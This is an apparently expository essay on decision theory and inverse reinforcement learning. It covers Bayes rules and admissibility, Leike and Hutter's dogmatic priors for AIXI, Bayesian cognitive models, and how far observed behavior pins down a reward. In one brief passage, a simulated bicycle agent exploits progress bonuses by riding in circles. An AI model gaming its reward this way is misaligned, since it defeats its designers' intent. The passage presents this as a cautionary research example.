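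The theorem would fail without the rules that involve chance. Suppose the system may instead look at a second lamp, which points left 85 percent of the time when the reward is on the left, but also 70 percent of the time when it is on the right. Following this lamp therefore has risks of 0.15 and 0.7. None of the four original rules dominates following it, yet no prior makes it the best choice. Tossing a coin to choose between always going left and following the first lamp does dominate it, with risks of 0.1 and 0.6.

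Now take any admissible rule and call its point r. Let Q be the set of all points that are lower than r in every coordinate. Q is convex, and it contains no point of the risk set, because a rule there would dominate the rule at r. The separating hyperplane theorem applies to two convex sets that don't overlap. It guarantees a flat boundary with one set on each side, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In algebraic terms, there are numbers p₁, …, pₖ, not all 0, such that

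p₁q₁ + … + pₖqₖ ≤ p₁s₁ + … + pₖsₖ

for every point q in Q and every point s in the risk set.

None of the numbers p₁, …, pₖ can be negative. If p₁ were, we could pick points in Q whose first coordinate lay further and further below zero, and the left side would grow without limit and exceed the right side. Since the numbers are all at least 0 and not all equal to 0, we can divide them by their total to get probabilities for the k states. The right side of the inequality is then the expected loss of the rule at s under those probabilities. Q contains points as close to r as we like, so the inequality also holds with r in place of q. No rule therefore has a lower expected loss than the rule at r, so the rule at r is a Bayes rule for the prior p₁, …, pₖ.

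The prior (p₁, …, pₖ) is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Following the lamp sits at a corner of the risk set, between edges with slopes of −4 and −1/4. These edges are perpendicular to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), so following the lamp is optimal for every prior for the left between 0.2 and 0.8. The edge between following the lamp and always going left has only one normal, so a system that tosses a coin between these two is optimal only if its prior for the left is exactly 0.8.

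Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, also described the problem as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician chooses a rule and an opponent chooses the state of the world. A prior is then a strategy in which the opponent picks the state at random, using the prior's probabilities.

### When a Bayes rule is inadmissible

The proof assumed only that no rule has a lower risk than r in every state. Some inadmissible rules meet this condition, so some Bayes rules are inadmissible. Suppose a lamp always points left when the reward is on the left, but points right only 60 percent of the time when the reward is on the right. Following the lamp has a risk of 0 when the reward is on the left and 0.4 when it is on the right. Always going left has risks of 0 and 1, so following the lamp dominates it. But a system certain that the reward is on the left expects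 no loss from either rule, so always going left is also a Bayes rule.

A Bayes rule can't be dominated if its prior gives every state a positive probability, because the dominating rule would have a lower expected loss. *Decision Theory* (2003), lecture notes from MIT, uses the same argument for infinitely many states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It also proves that a rule is admissible if it is the only Bayes rule for its prior.

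In Rougier's statement of Wald's theorem, when there are finitely many states, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for a prior that gives every state a positive probability. This is right when there are finitely many deterministic rules, as with the lamp, because the risk set then has straight edges. With infinitely many, the risk set can have a curved edge, and the statement may fail. Suppose the risk set is a disc of radius 1 centered on (1, 1). Its leftmost point, (0, 1), is admissible because every other point has a higher risk in the first state. But the only tangent to the disc there is vertical, so the prior has to give the first state a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 0.

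### Infinitely many states

Wald's theorem must also be modified when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the unknown state can be any real number. A system measures it with a normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the true value. If it reports the measurement unchanged, its risk is 1 whatever the true value is. This rule is admissible, but it isn't a Bayes rule for any prior. A system whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 should multiply the measurement by 100/101, which reduces its expected loss to about 0.99. With a wider normal prior, it should shrink the measurement less, but still by some amount.

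Reporting the measurement is therefore a limit of Bayes rules. It also follows directly from Bayes's formula if all numbers get equal weight. This weighting is an improper prior because the weights add up to infinity instead of 1. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that admissible rules come from improper priors under stricter conditions than the finite theorem needs.

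Improper priors can also justify inadmissible rules. Suppose the system has to estimate three unrelated numbers from one measurement of each, and its loss is the sum of the three squared errors. Equal weights again lead it to report the measurements unchanged, which has a risk of 3. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein found that some other rule has a lower risk whatever the true numbers are. One such rule multiplies all three measurements by 1 − 1/(x² + y² + z²), where x, y and z are the measurements. Its risk is only 2 if the true numbers are all 0. Rougier reports that the discovery caused consternation.

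Others have widened the notion of a prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures* does so with infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. It shows that a rule comes within an infinitesimal of the lowest expected loss for some prior of this wider kind exactly when no alternative beats it by some fixed amount in every state. Ordinary priors are enough if each rule's risk varies continuously with the state and the states form a compact space, such as the numbers from 0 to 100. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) finds that, in every decision problem, a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes optimal in a suitably reinterpreted sense. If risks are bounded, finitely additive priors are enough. Such a prior can spread a total probability of 1 evenly over all the whole numbers, giving each one a probability of 0.

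With these repairs, an observer who may choose the prior can justify every admissible rule. Some problems have no admissible rule. In an exercise in *Decision Theory*, someone chooses a positive number a and loses 1/a, so a larger number would always have been better.

### Trading beliefs against stakes

A rule's expected loss is a sum of probabilities times losses, so the prior and the loss affect it only through their product. If we multiply the probability of a state by some number and divide every loss in that state by the same number, each rule's expected loss stays the same.

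Suppose one system gives each end of the corridor a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 if it misses the reward on either side. Another gives the left a probability of 0.8 and the right 0.2, and it loses 1 if it misses a reward on the left and 4 if it misses one on the right. Probability times loss is 0.5 on each side for the first system and 0.8 on each side for the second. The expected loss of every rule is therefore 1.6 times as high for the second system, so both systems rank the rules in the same order. Following the lamp has an expected loss of 0.2 for the first system and 0.32 for the second, while either constant rule has an expected loss of 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Both systems follow the lamp, and an observer who sees all their choices in this problem can't tell them apart.

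Even a very strong belief can be offset by a change in utilities. A system that is 99 percent sure that the reward is on the left will still follow the lamp if missing a reward on the right is between about 25 and 396 times as bad as missing one on the left. Similarly, a change in either beliefs or utilities could explain why the doctor treats every coughing man. With her original utilities, she loses 60 if she leaves a sick patient alone and 10 if she treats a healthy one, so she should treat if the probability of cancer is above one in seven.

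People's bets don't always show what they believe. A homeowner who pays $500 for insurance that pays out $100,000 after a fire may think the chance of a fire is above 0.5 percent. Or she may think it is lower, but expect to need the money more if her house burns down.

Trading of this kind can't make it optimal to reverse the lamp. Following the lamp has a lower expected loss than reversing it as long as missing the reward is worse than finding it in at least one state that the system considers possible, and never better. But if the observer may choose the losses freely, they can assign a loss of 1 to finding the "reward" and 0 to missing it, for example because the "reward" is a trap, and then the system should reverse the lamp. All four rules are therefore optimal for some combination of prior and loss, so calling the system optimal rules out none of them.

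### More worlds, fewer exclusions

Even with the losses fixed, a small change in what counts as a state of the world can justify reversing the lamp. So far a state has specified only where the reward is, and the lamp has been right 80 percent of the time in each. Suppose a state also specifies which way the lamp points. There are then four states, and each rule finds the reward in two of them. Following the lamp succeeds where the lamp points at the reward, and reversing it succeeds where it points away. No rule succeeds everywhere that another one does, so none dominates another. A system that believes the lamp is wrong 80 percent of the time should reverse it.

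The lamp's known reliability ruled out reversing it. Once the reliability is a matter of opinion, reversing the lamp is no longer ruled out, and experience doesn't have to rule it out again. If a state specifies what the lamp does on every day, a system can see the lamp be right for a thousand days and still reverse it on the next, because its prior favored a lamp that works for exactly a thousand days.

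A similar construction works for any procedure that doesn't involve chance. Suppose the world ends after the first step with probability 1/2, after the second with probability 1/4, after the third with probability 1/8, and so on. When it ends, the system receives a reward of 1 if its last action was the one the procedure prescribes, and otherwise nothing. Each step the system reaches has an even chance of being the last, so the prescribed action has an expected reward of 1/2 and any other action has none. The choice doesn't affect later rewards, because only the last action counts and the system can't influence when the world ends. The patrol that walks the corridor from wall to wall is therefore the only optimal behavior under a prior built for it, and the same is true of any other such pattern. The construction depends on counting rewards as part of the world. The prior then does what the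 reward for obeying a rule did earlier, when the observer could choose any utility function.

The choice of prior can matter even when the prior gives a positive probability to every computable environment. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has such a prior, with more probability on environments that have shorter programs. It takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. The length of a program depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. This choice hardly matters for predicting a sequence of bits, since changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such guarantee exists for choosing actions.

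Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any universal prior and any policy that a computer could carry out. It then adds an environment that behaves just as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent obeys the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first disobedience. This environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the original prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. As long as the agent obeys, the two predict the same observations, so its belief in the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale their discounted sum to the same range, so disobeying has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If obeying has an expected value above ε, it is the only optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that disobeying would be punished, and it obeys whenever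 it expects obeying to earn more than 1 percent of the highest possible reward.

In the corridor with a reward of 1 in cell 3, LRL alternates between cells 2 and 3 when it starts in either of them, and collects about half of the possible reward. With a small enough ε, an agent whose prior is dogmatic about LRL will do this forever and never find out that it could have stayed in cell 3. If it starts in cell 1, LRL earns nothing. The agent gradually learns this, since AIXI's predictions about its own policy become accurate over time. Once it expects less than ε from LRL, the threat no longer guarantees that it will follow LRL. Leike and Hutter give another example, in which the agent does worse than random guessing. It receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. An agent that cares only about the next reward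 is immune here, because no later punishment can deter it.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which only that policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter also construct a single universal prior under which all policies are optimal. With two possible actions, this prior is equivalent to a random switch that may swap them at each step of the agent's life, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does.

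Pareto optimality compares policies without a prior, but it doesn't exclude any of them here either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, which is admissibility with environments as the states. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. If a rival dominated a given policy, the two would have to act differently after some shared history. Some environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action matches the given policy's, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". For example, a lamp that points the wrong way is a buddy environment for the policy of doing the opposite of what the lamp indicates. Buddy environments are very simple, so the result also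 holds for much smaller classes of environments.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the dogmatic prior to any Bayesian mixture over a similar class of environments. For each environment, the prior puts far more weight on a copy that differs only in punishing deviation from the prescribed policy.

Leike and Hutter regard their constructions as unnatural and consider how to exclude them. One could require that a short program translate between the machine behind the prior and some standard machine. They estimate that specifying a dogmatic machine takes about as many extra bits as specifying the policy it protects, plus a few more, so a dogmatic prior would need many extra bits for a complicated policy but few for a simple one such as doing nothing. The requirement also leaves open which machine is the standard. They note that Bayesian agents do recover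 from bad priors in ergodic MDPs, where the agent can't permanently cut itself off from any state, but only if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. An agent with a fixed discount factor, like the corridor's 0.9, doesn't do this. They conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of machine.

### Priors fitted to people

Psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner have the same freedom to choose a prior, and their critics ask whether any result could refute the models. Two of these critics, Bowers and Davis, use as a leading example a model of motion perception that Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson published in 2002. Objects seem to move more slowly when they have little contrast with their background. The model explains this by assuming that people expect slow movement and rely on that expectation more when the visual evidence is poor. Weiss, Simoncelli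 and Adelson acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. In 2006, Thompson, Brooks and Hammett reported that at higher speeds, low contrast often makes objects seem faster. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that a prior that rises at high speeds would fit such data.

A model of this kind can be refuted even if its prior is free. If the measurement error is normal with a known spread and the loss is the squared error, then under any prior the best estimate never falls as the measured speed rises. No prior could make falling estimates optimal, just as none could make it optimal to reverse the lamp. The same prior must also account for behavior with both good and poor evidence. A system that follows a lamp that is right 60 percent of the time must have a prior for the left between 0.4 and 0.6, so it would not be optimal for it to ignore a lamp that is right 90 percent of the time.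 But these predictions require a known level of noise. Weiss and colleagues also introduced a function that converts an object's contrast into perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis object that its only justification was the better fit. If a modeler can adjust both the prior and the noise to the data, much less could count against the model.

Bowers and Davis make a similar complaint about Dennis Norris's Bayesian Reader, a model of how people recognize words. Its prior for a word began as the word's frequency in the language, but Norris noted that it could also reflect other influences, such as the age at which people learn the word. A brief flash of "table" helps people recognize "TABLE", and in the model this happens because the word's prior temporarily increases. Norris and his colleagues also revised how the model represents letters, because the original scheme couldn't explain why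 "talbe" helps with "TABLE". Norris had written in 2006 that consideration of the data had not changed the model in any way, which may have been fair to the first version but doesn't fit the later ones. Bowers and Davis also object to fitted utilities, as when researchers explain goalkeepers' habit of jumping too early by supposing that a goal feels worse to a keeper who stood still.

Griffiths, Norris and colleagues replied that critics should distinguish a model from a framework. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and experiments can refute it. A framework, such as Bayesian modeling or the germ theory of disease, is a set of tools for building models, and it survives if those models are productive. They also argued that behavior can't be optimal without a stated problem, so a Bayesian model's content lies in its claims about the problem people are solving. The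 lamp example supports this, since whether it is optimal to follow the lamp depends on the lamp's reliability, the losses and the prior.

In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) accepted that a framework should be judged by its productivity. But they pointed out that the prior in the Bayesian Reader could still be changed, and that a later version used a different method to decide whether a string of letters is a word, while the claim that readers are nearly optimal stayed the same. Any single version with a stated prior can fail, as Griffiths and colleagues say, but if each failure leads only to a new prior, the data never test the claim of optimality itself.

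In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticized what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the practice of deriving theories of the mind from the structure of the environment with little attention to mechanisms. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that nobody did this, and that Bayesian researchers rigorously compare models and pay close attention to the environment. Studying the environment is one way to get a prior without fitting it to the behavior being explained. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected data on how various quantities are distributed and predicted people's judgments directly from those distributions. Another way is to fit a prior in one task and use it in a new one.

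Even when the prior has been measured, a modeler who can still choose how much a loss in each state matters regains all the freedom that the measurement took away. Suppose someone checks the corridor every day and finds the reward on the left exactly half the time. A system that always goes left is still optimal if missing a reward on the left is at least four times as bad for it as missing one on the right.

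## What observed behavior leaves open about the reward

An observer can ask which rewards are compatible with a system's behavior, instead of inventing one that fits. Suppose the observer knows how the environment works and how heavily the system discounts the future, sees what the system does in every state, and assumes that it acts optimally. Inferring the reward from this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether a controller's optimal behavior reveals the costs it minimizes. In general, the behavior doesn't fully reveal them. The set of compatible rewards has a known shape, and it is much smaller if the system makes mistakes of a known kind than if it makes none.

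### The rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the whole set for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be the matrix whose rows give the chances of moving from each state to every other when the system follows policy π, and P_a the same matrix for a system that always takes action a. With γ as the discount factor and I as the identity matrix, π is optimal if and only if

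(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a and in every row.

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of following π from each state. Multiplying it by P_π gives the expected value of the next state under the policy, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value of the next state after taking a instead. The condition therefore requires that taking a different action once and then returning to π never increases the expected value. Checking single departures is enough, because a series of departures can only increase the expected value if some single departure does.

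Take LLL, the corridor policy of always going left, with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for arriving in cells 1, 2 and 3. As before, V(1) is the value of arriving in cell 1, and so on. Under LLL,

- V(1) = 10r₁
- V(2) = r₂ + 9r₁
- V(3) = r₃ + 0.9r₂ + 8.1r₁

Staying in cell 1 is at least as good as moving to cell 2 if V(1) ≥ V(2), which simplifies to r₁ ≥ r₂. Going left from cell 3 is at least as good as staying there if V(2) ≥ V(3), which simplifies to r₃ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₁. Going left from cell 2 is at least as good as going right if V(1) ≥ V(3), which follows from the other two conditions. So LLL is optimal exactly when r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₃ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₁.

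The rewards (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0.9, −5) all meet these conditions, and each makes LLL the only optimal policy, but they describe very different systems. With (1, 0, 0), only cell 1 gives a reward. With (1, 0, 0.5), cell 3 is a reasonable second choice. With (1, 0.9, −5), cell 2 is nearly as good as cell 1, and cell 3 is a place to avoid.

Every constant reward, including zero, also meets the conditions, as it does for every policy. If we plot the three rewards as a point in space, each inequality keeps the point on one side of a plane. The two planes for LLL meet along the line of constant rewards, so the compatible rewards fill a wedge with that line as its edge. The other five policies that cell rewards can single out have wedges with the same edge. For LRL and RLR, only the constant rewards on that edge are compatible.

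An observer who sees runs instead of whole policies learns less about the reward. A system that follows LLL from cell 2 never enters cell 3, so its path is optimal whenever r₁ is at least as large as r₂ and r₃. One such reward is (1, 0, 0.95), under which an optimal system would stay in cell 3 if it started there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, in general, rewards in states the optimal policy never visits can vary almost freely, as long as they don't make going there worthwhile.

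### Ng and Russell's extra criteria

Because the zero reward is always a solution, Ng and Russell needed a further rule for choosing among solutions. They chose the reward that maximizes the difference in value between the policy's action and the next best one, summed over all states, while keeping each reward within fixed limits. They also allowed a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, because they considered a reward function with mostly small or zero values simpler. This problem can be solved by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. For larger problems, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, and one of their algorithms needs only a set of observed runs.

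For LLL the sum of the differences is 3.8r₁ − 1.8r₂ − 2r₃. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the best choice is (1, −1, −1). With a penalty between 2 and 3.8 per unit of reward, it is (1, 0, 0). Above 3.8, the zero reward is again the best choice. Ng and Russell suggested raising the penalty to just below the point where the reward becomes zero, which gives (1, 0, 0) here.

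The method gives (1, 0, 0), which most people would probably guess too, for every system that follows LLL, including one whose rewards are really (1, 0.9, −5). The extra criteria select the description an analyst finds simplest, without using further evidence about the system.

### Rewards for a system that makes mistakes

Much of the later work on IRL assumes that the system is soft-optimal. A soft-optimal system takes better actions more often, choosing action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and λ sets the amount of noise. The system almost always takes the best action when λ is near 0 and chooses nearly at random when λ is very large. One way to get such a policy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the system's choices are, to its ordinary reward.

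Cao and colleagues work out every reward compatible with a given soft-optimal policy. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of taking a in s, which must be above zero for every action. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

makes π the soft-optimal policy, where T(s′|s, a) is the chance of moving from s to s′ under a, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. It is also the only reward for which v(s) is the value of being in s, with the entropy bonus included.

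The formula comes from writing Q(s, a) in two ways. The probabilities of a soft-optimal policy equal exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ), so Q(s, a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s). Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting that discounted value leaves f(s, a). Cao and colleagues prove the remaining step, that v is the only possible value function for this reward.

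Suppose a system in the corridor goes left three times out of four from every cell, and λ is 1. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the probability, which is −0.29 for going left and −1.39 for going right. This is a trivial rationalization, since it gives a move a higher reward only because the system makes it more often. Now let v be 10 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. The reward for going right from cell 1 becomes 8.61, and the reward for staying there becomes 0.71. Leaving has the higher immediate reward, but the system still stays three times out of four because being in cell 1 next is worth another 9. Both rewards fit the behavior equally well. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly set v to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the system ignores the future.

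With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, which are the values v(s). In the corridor, there are six rewards, three observed probabilities and three free values.

The claim that a system is soft-optimal for some reward therefore has very little content. It rules out policies that never take some available action, including all eight deterministic policies in the corridor. But no finite run can refute it, because a soft-optimal system that almost always goes left could produce a run of left moves of any length.

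### Potential shaping

Changing v in the formula adds a term that researchers already knew from a practical problem. A reward that comes only at the goal is hard to learn from, so designers often add bonuses for progress. These bonuses can change which behavior is optimal. Suppose the reward in the corridor is 1 for each arrival in cell 3, and a designer adds 2 for each step from cell 2 to cell 3. From cell 2, going to cell 3 and staying there is now worth 12, but going back and forth between them is worth 15.8. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, discuss a system learning to ride a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for approaching its goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it was not penalized for moving away.

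They showed that bonuses are safe if they come from a potential, which is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The new reward for a step from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the system starts but not on what it does. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on.

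In the corridor, let Φ be 20/9 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. Stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 still earns the bonus of 2, but stepping back now brings a penalty of 20/9, and each step spent staying in cell 3 brings a penalty of 2/9. Starting from cell 2, moving to cell 3 and staying there is worth 10, and going back and forth between the two cells is worth 5.26, the same as before the designer added anything.

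Potential shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number both preserve the optimal policies in every environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, we can't rule out that any other change to the reward will make the wrong policy optimal.

Shaping doesn't affect soft-optimal policies either, because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Adding a function u to v in Cao and colleagues' formula is the same as shaping the reward with the potential −u. So if rewards depend only on the state and the action, all rewards compatible with a given soft-optimal policy are shaped versions of one another.

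### Why noisy behavior reveals more

The set of rewards compatible with a perfectly optimal policy is larger. Skalse and colleagues describe it for a policy that sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, so that the observer can see any ties. Each state s can have any value Ψ(s). The expected reward for each optimal action must equal Ψ(s) minus the discounted expected value of the next state, and the expected reward for every other action must be lower, by any amount.

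An optimal policy therefore shows which actions are worse but not how much worse. A soft-optimal policy also shows how much worse, because the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their values. If a system follows LLL without noise, the observer knows only that going right is a mistake in each cell. The table shows how much that mistake lowers the total under each of the three example rewards, and how often a noisy system with that reward would go left. The calculations are for λ = 1 and a system that judges each move by the best total it could get afterward.

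| Rewards in cells 1, 2, 3 | Cost of going right once from cells 1, 2, 3 | Chance of going left from cells 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1.9, 0.9 | 73%, 87%, 71% |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 0.4 | 73%, 80%, 60% |
| 1, 0.9, −5 | 0.1, 6.09, 5.99 | 52%, 99.8%, 99.8% |

All three systems behave identically without noise, but with noise a few hundred observations would be enough to tell them apart. For example, the system whose reward penalizes cell 3 loses little reward by leaving cell 1, so it leaves almost half the time.

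A system that judges moves this way is called Boltzmann-rational. It acts as though it will make no mistakes after the current move. The soft-optimal system in Cao and colleagues' formula instead takes its own future noise and entropy bonuses into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of policy determine the reward up to the same two changes, potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for the different places an action might lead but keeps their average the same.

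Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when a person judges which of two runs is better. If the person never errs, the comparisons reveal only how the runs rank. If the person errs more often when the runs are closer in value, as the exponential formula predicts, the frequency of errors also reveals how far apart the values are. A ranking isn't always enough for choosing actions. For example, knowing that someone prefers A to B and B to C doesn't show whether they would take B for certain over an even chance of A or C.

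This advantage depends on knowing the form of the noise. If a person makes the wrong choice one time in ten however far apart the runs are, or a system errs one time in ten however much reward it loses, an observer can't infer the size of the difference from the error rate. It also takes plenty of data, because a system that rarely errs is in practice almost as uninformative as one that never does. The system with rewards (1, 0.9, −5) goes right from cell 2 only about once in 440 visits. If that mistake reduced the total reward by 8 instead of 6, it would happen about once in 3,000 visits, and an observer who sees 100 visits can't tell the two cases apart.

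### Results from economics

Economists reached this result earlier for dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person picks one of several options at each step, and each option's reward includes a random part that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much about the rewards such choices leave undetermined. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates their result with short proofs. Two reward functions give the same choice probabilities in the same environment exactly when they differ by a potential.

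Kang also proves that if the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the economists' model predicts exactly the same behavior as the soft-optimal model with λ = 1. In the economists' model, the person always takes the option that is best at that moment, and what looks like noise comes from reasons the researcher can't see. No amount of data on states and actions can show which account is right. If the corridor system goes right from cell 2 one time in ten, an observer can say that these moves were errors or that the system had a private reason for them.

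Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, for example, that action is replacing the engine, and its cost comes from a source other than the data on when managers replaced engines. Magnac and Thesmar showed that the observed behavior then determines all the other rewards. Suppose the reward for going left is 0 in every corridor cell. The system that goes left three times out of four must then have a reward of −ln 3, or about −1.10, for going right.

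Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. For the same reason, it adds no empirical content. Every policy that sometimes takes each action still has a compatible reward, but now it has only one. A unique answer can make a description look better supported than it is. In the bus case, a researcher can check the price of an engine, but there may be no fact to check about what going left is worth to the corridor system.

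Limiting rewards to cells rules out some behavior. For a soft-optimal system with cell rewards, the log odds of going left are (V(1) − V(2))/λ in cell 1, (V(1) − V(3))/λ in cell 2 and (V(2) − V(3))/λ in cell 3, where the values now allow for whatever noise the system expects. The log odds in cell 2 are the sum of the other two, so the odds in cell 2 must be the product of the odds in cells 1 and 3. The system that goes left with odds of 3:1 everywhere breaks this rule, because its odds in cell 2 would have to be 9:1. A system that slips one time in ten regardless of the stakes also breaks it. So does a noisy version of LRL, because it favors left in cells 1 and 3 but right in cell 2.

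If the odds do pass, they determine the cell rewards up to an added constant, provided that λ is known. Two states are linked if the system can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that, in environments without chance, the rewards are determined up to a constant if and only if chains of such links connect all the states. These chains connect all the cells in the corridor, but not on a ring of four numbered cells where each step leads to a neighboring cell. Every step on the ring goes from an even cell to an odd one or back, so even cells are never linked to odd ones. Adding 0.9 to the reward in each even cell and subtracting 1 in each odd cell therefore doesn't change how the system behaves.

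A deadline can also help identify the reward. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the odds of each move depend only on immediate rewards. At earlier steps they also depend on what comes afterward, so comparing the steps separates immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues' results imply that three steps starting in cell 1 are enough to determine all six rewards for moves in the corridor up to a constant. The observer has to know the choice probabilities at each step and any extra reward given at the end, and the rewards for moves must stay the same throughout. If they can change from step to step, the original ambiguity returns.

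Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is also meant to learn the split between reward and potential directly. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from a learner's, using a score made of a reward part and a potential part. Kang shows that even if training succeeds perfectly in a deterministic environment, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which the observer could have estimated without a classifier. The method can recover the reward itself only if the reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic and suitably connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

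*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory to environments where states and actions can be continuous, such as the joint angles of a robot. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, it shows that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed runs. This error measure gives little weight to differences that barely show in behavior, so more runs don't remove the ambiguity that shaping creates.

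### When the ambiguity matters

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of IRL. Understanding what a system is trying to achieve requires its actual reward, but any inferred reward that produces the right behavior is enough to imitate it.

Most of this ambiguity doesn't matter for acting optimally in the environment where the system was observed, because shaping, positive scaling and redistribution all leave the optimal policies unchanged. A reward inferred from a soft-optimal policy is therefore enough to compute an optimal policy. But a reward inferred from an optimal policy generally isn't enough to compute the soft-optimal one, because an optimal policy doesn't show how much better one action is than another.

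Other ambiguities cause trouble even there. The zero reward fits LLL but gives a learner no reason to go left. If the observer has only seen the system start in cell 2, the inferred rewards may be (1, 0, 0.95), and a learner that starts in cell 3 will stay there, whereas the original system would have moved left. Skalse and colleagues also note that learning algorithms often fall short of an optimal policy, so the ranking of the other policies matters. Suppose the system is equally likely to start in each cell and a learner ends up with either LLR, which stays at whichever wall it reaches, or RLL, which eventually moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2. With rewards (1, 0, 0), LLR is worth 6.7 on average and RLL 4.9. With rewards (1, 0.9, −5), LLR is worth −10 and RLL 9.5. LLL is the best policy in both cases, but the ranking of LLR and RLL is reversed.

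The harm is greater if the environment changes, as in the earlier example of a new wall. If a wall between cells 1 and 2 confines the system to cells 2 and 3, a system with rewards (1, 0, 0) has no preference between them, one with (1, 0, 0.5) goes to cell 3 and stays, and one with (1, 0.9, −5) stays in cell 2. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do under a new government policy, because their best choices change with the policy.

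Even shaping can be harmful if the observer records the reward as a table of states and actions. In the earlier example, where Φ was 20/9 in cell 3, the table gives a reward of 3 for going right from cell 2, including the 1 for reaching cell 3. If a wall now separates these cells, a system that follows the table will push against the wall forever, receiving 3 each time. The guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved requires recalculating the bonus from the step the system actually makes. Bumping into the wall leaves the system in cell 2, so the bonus is 0 and the system has no reason to push.

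Redistribution remains a problem even if rewards depend on where the system lands. Suppose the floor is icy and an attempt to go right from cell 1 ends in a slip one time in ten. One reward function gives 1 for every attempt. Another gives 10 for a slip and 0 for reaching cell 2. Both average 1 per attempt, so no behavior on this floor can distinguish them. The second function's average would fall to 0 if the ice melted and rise to 5 if slips became as common as successes.

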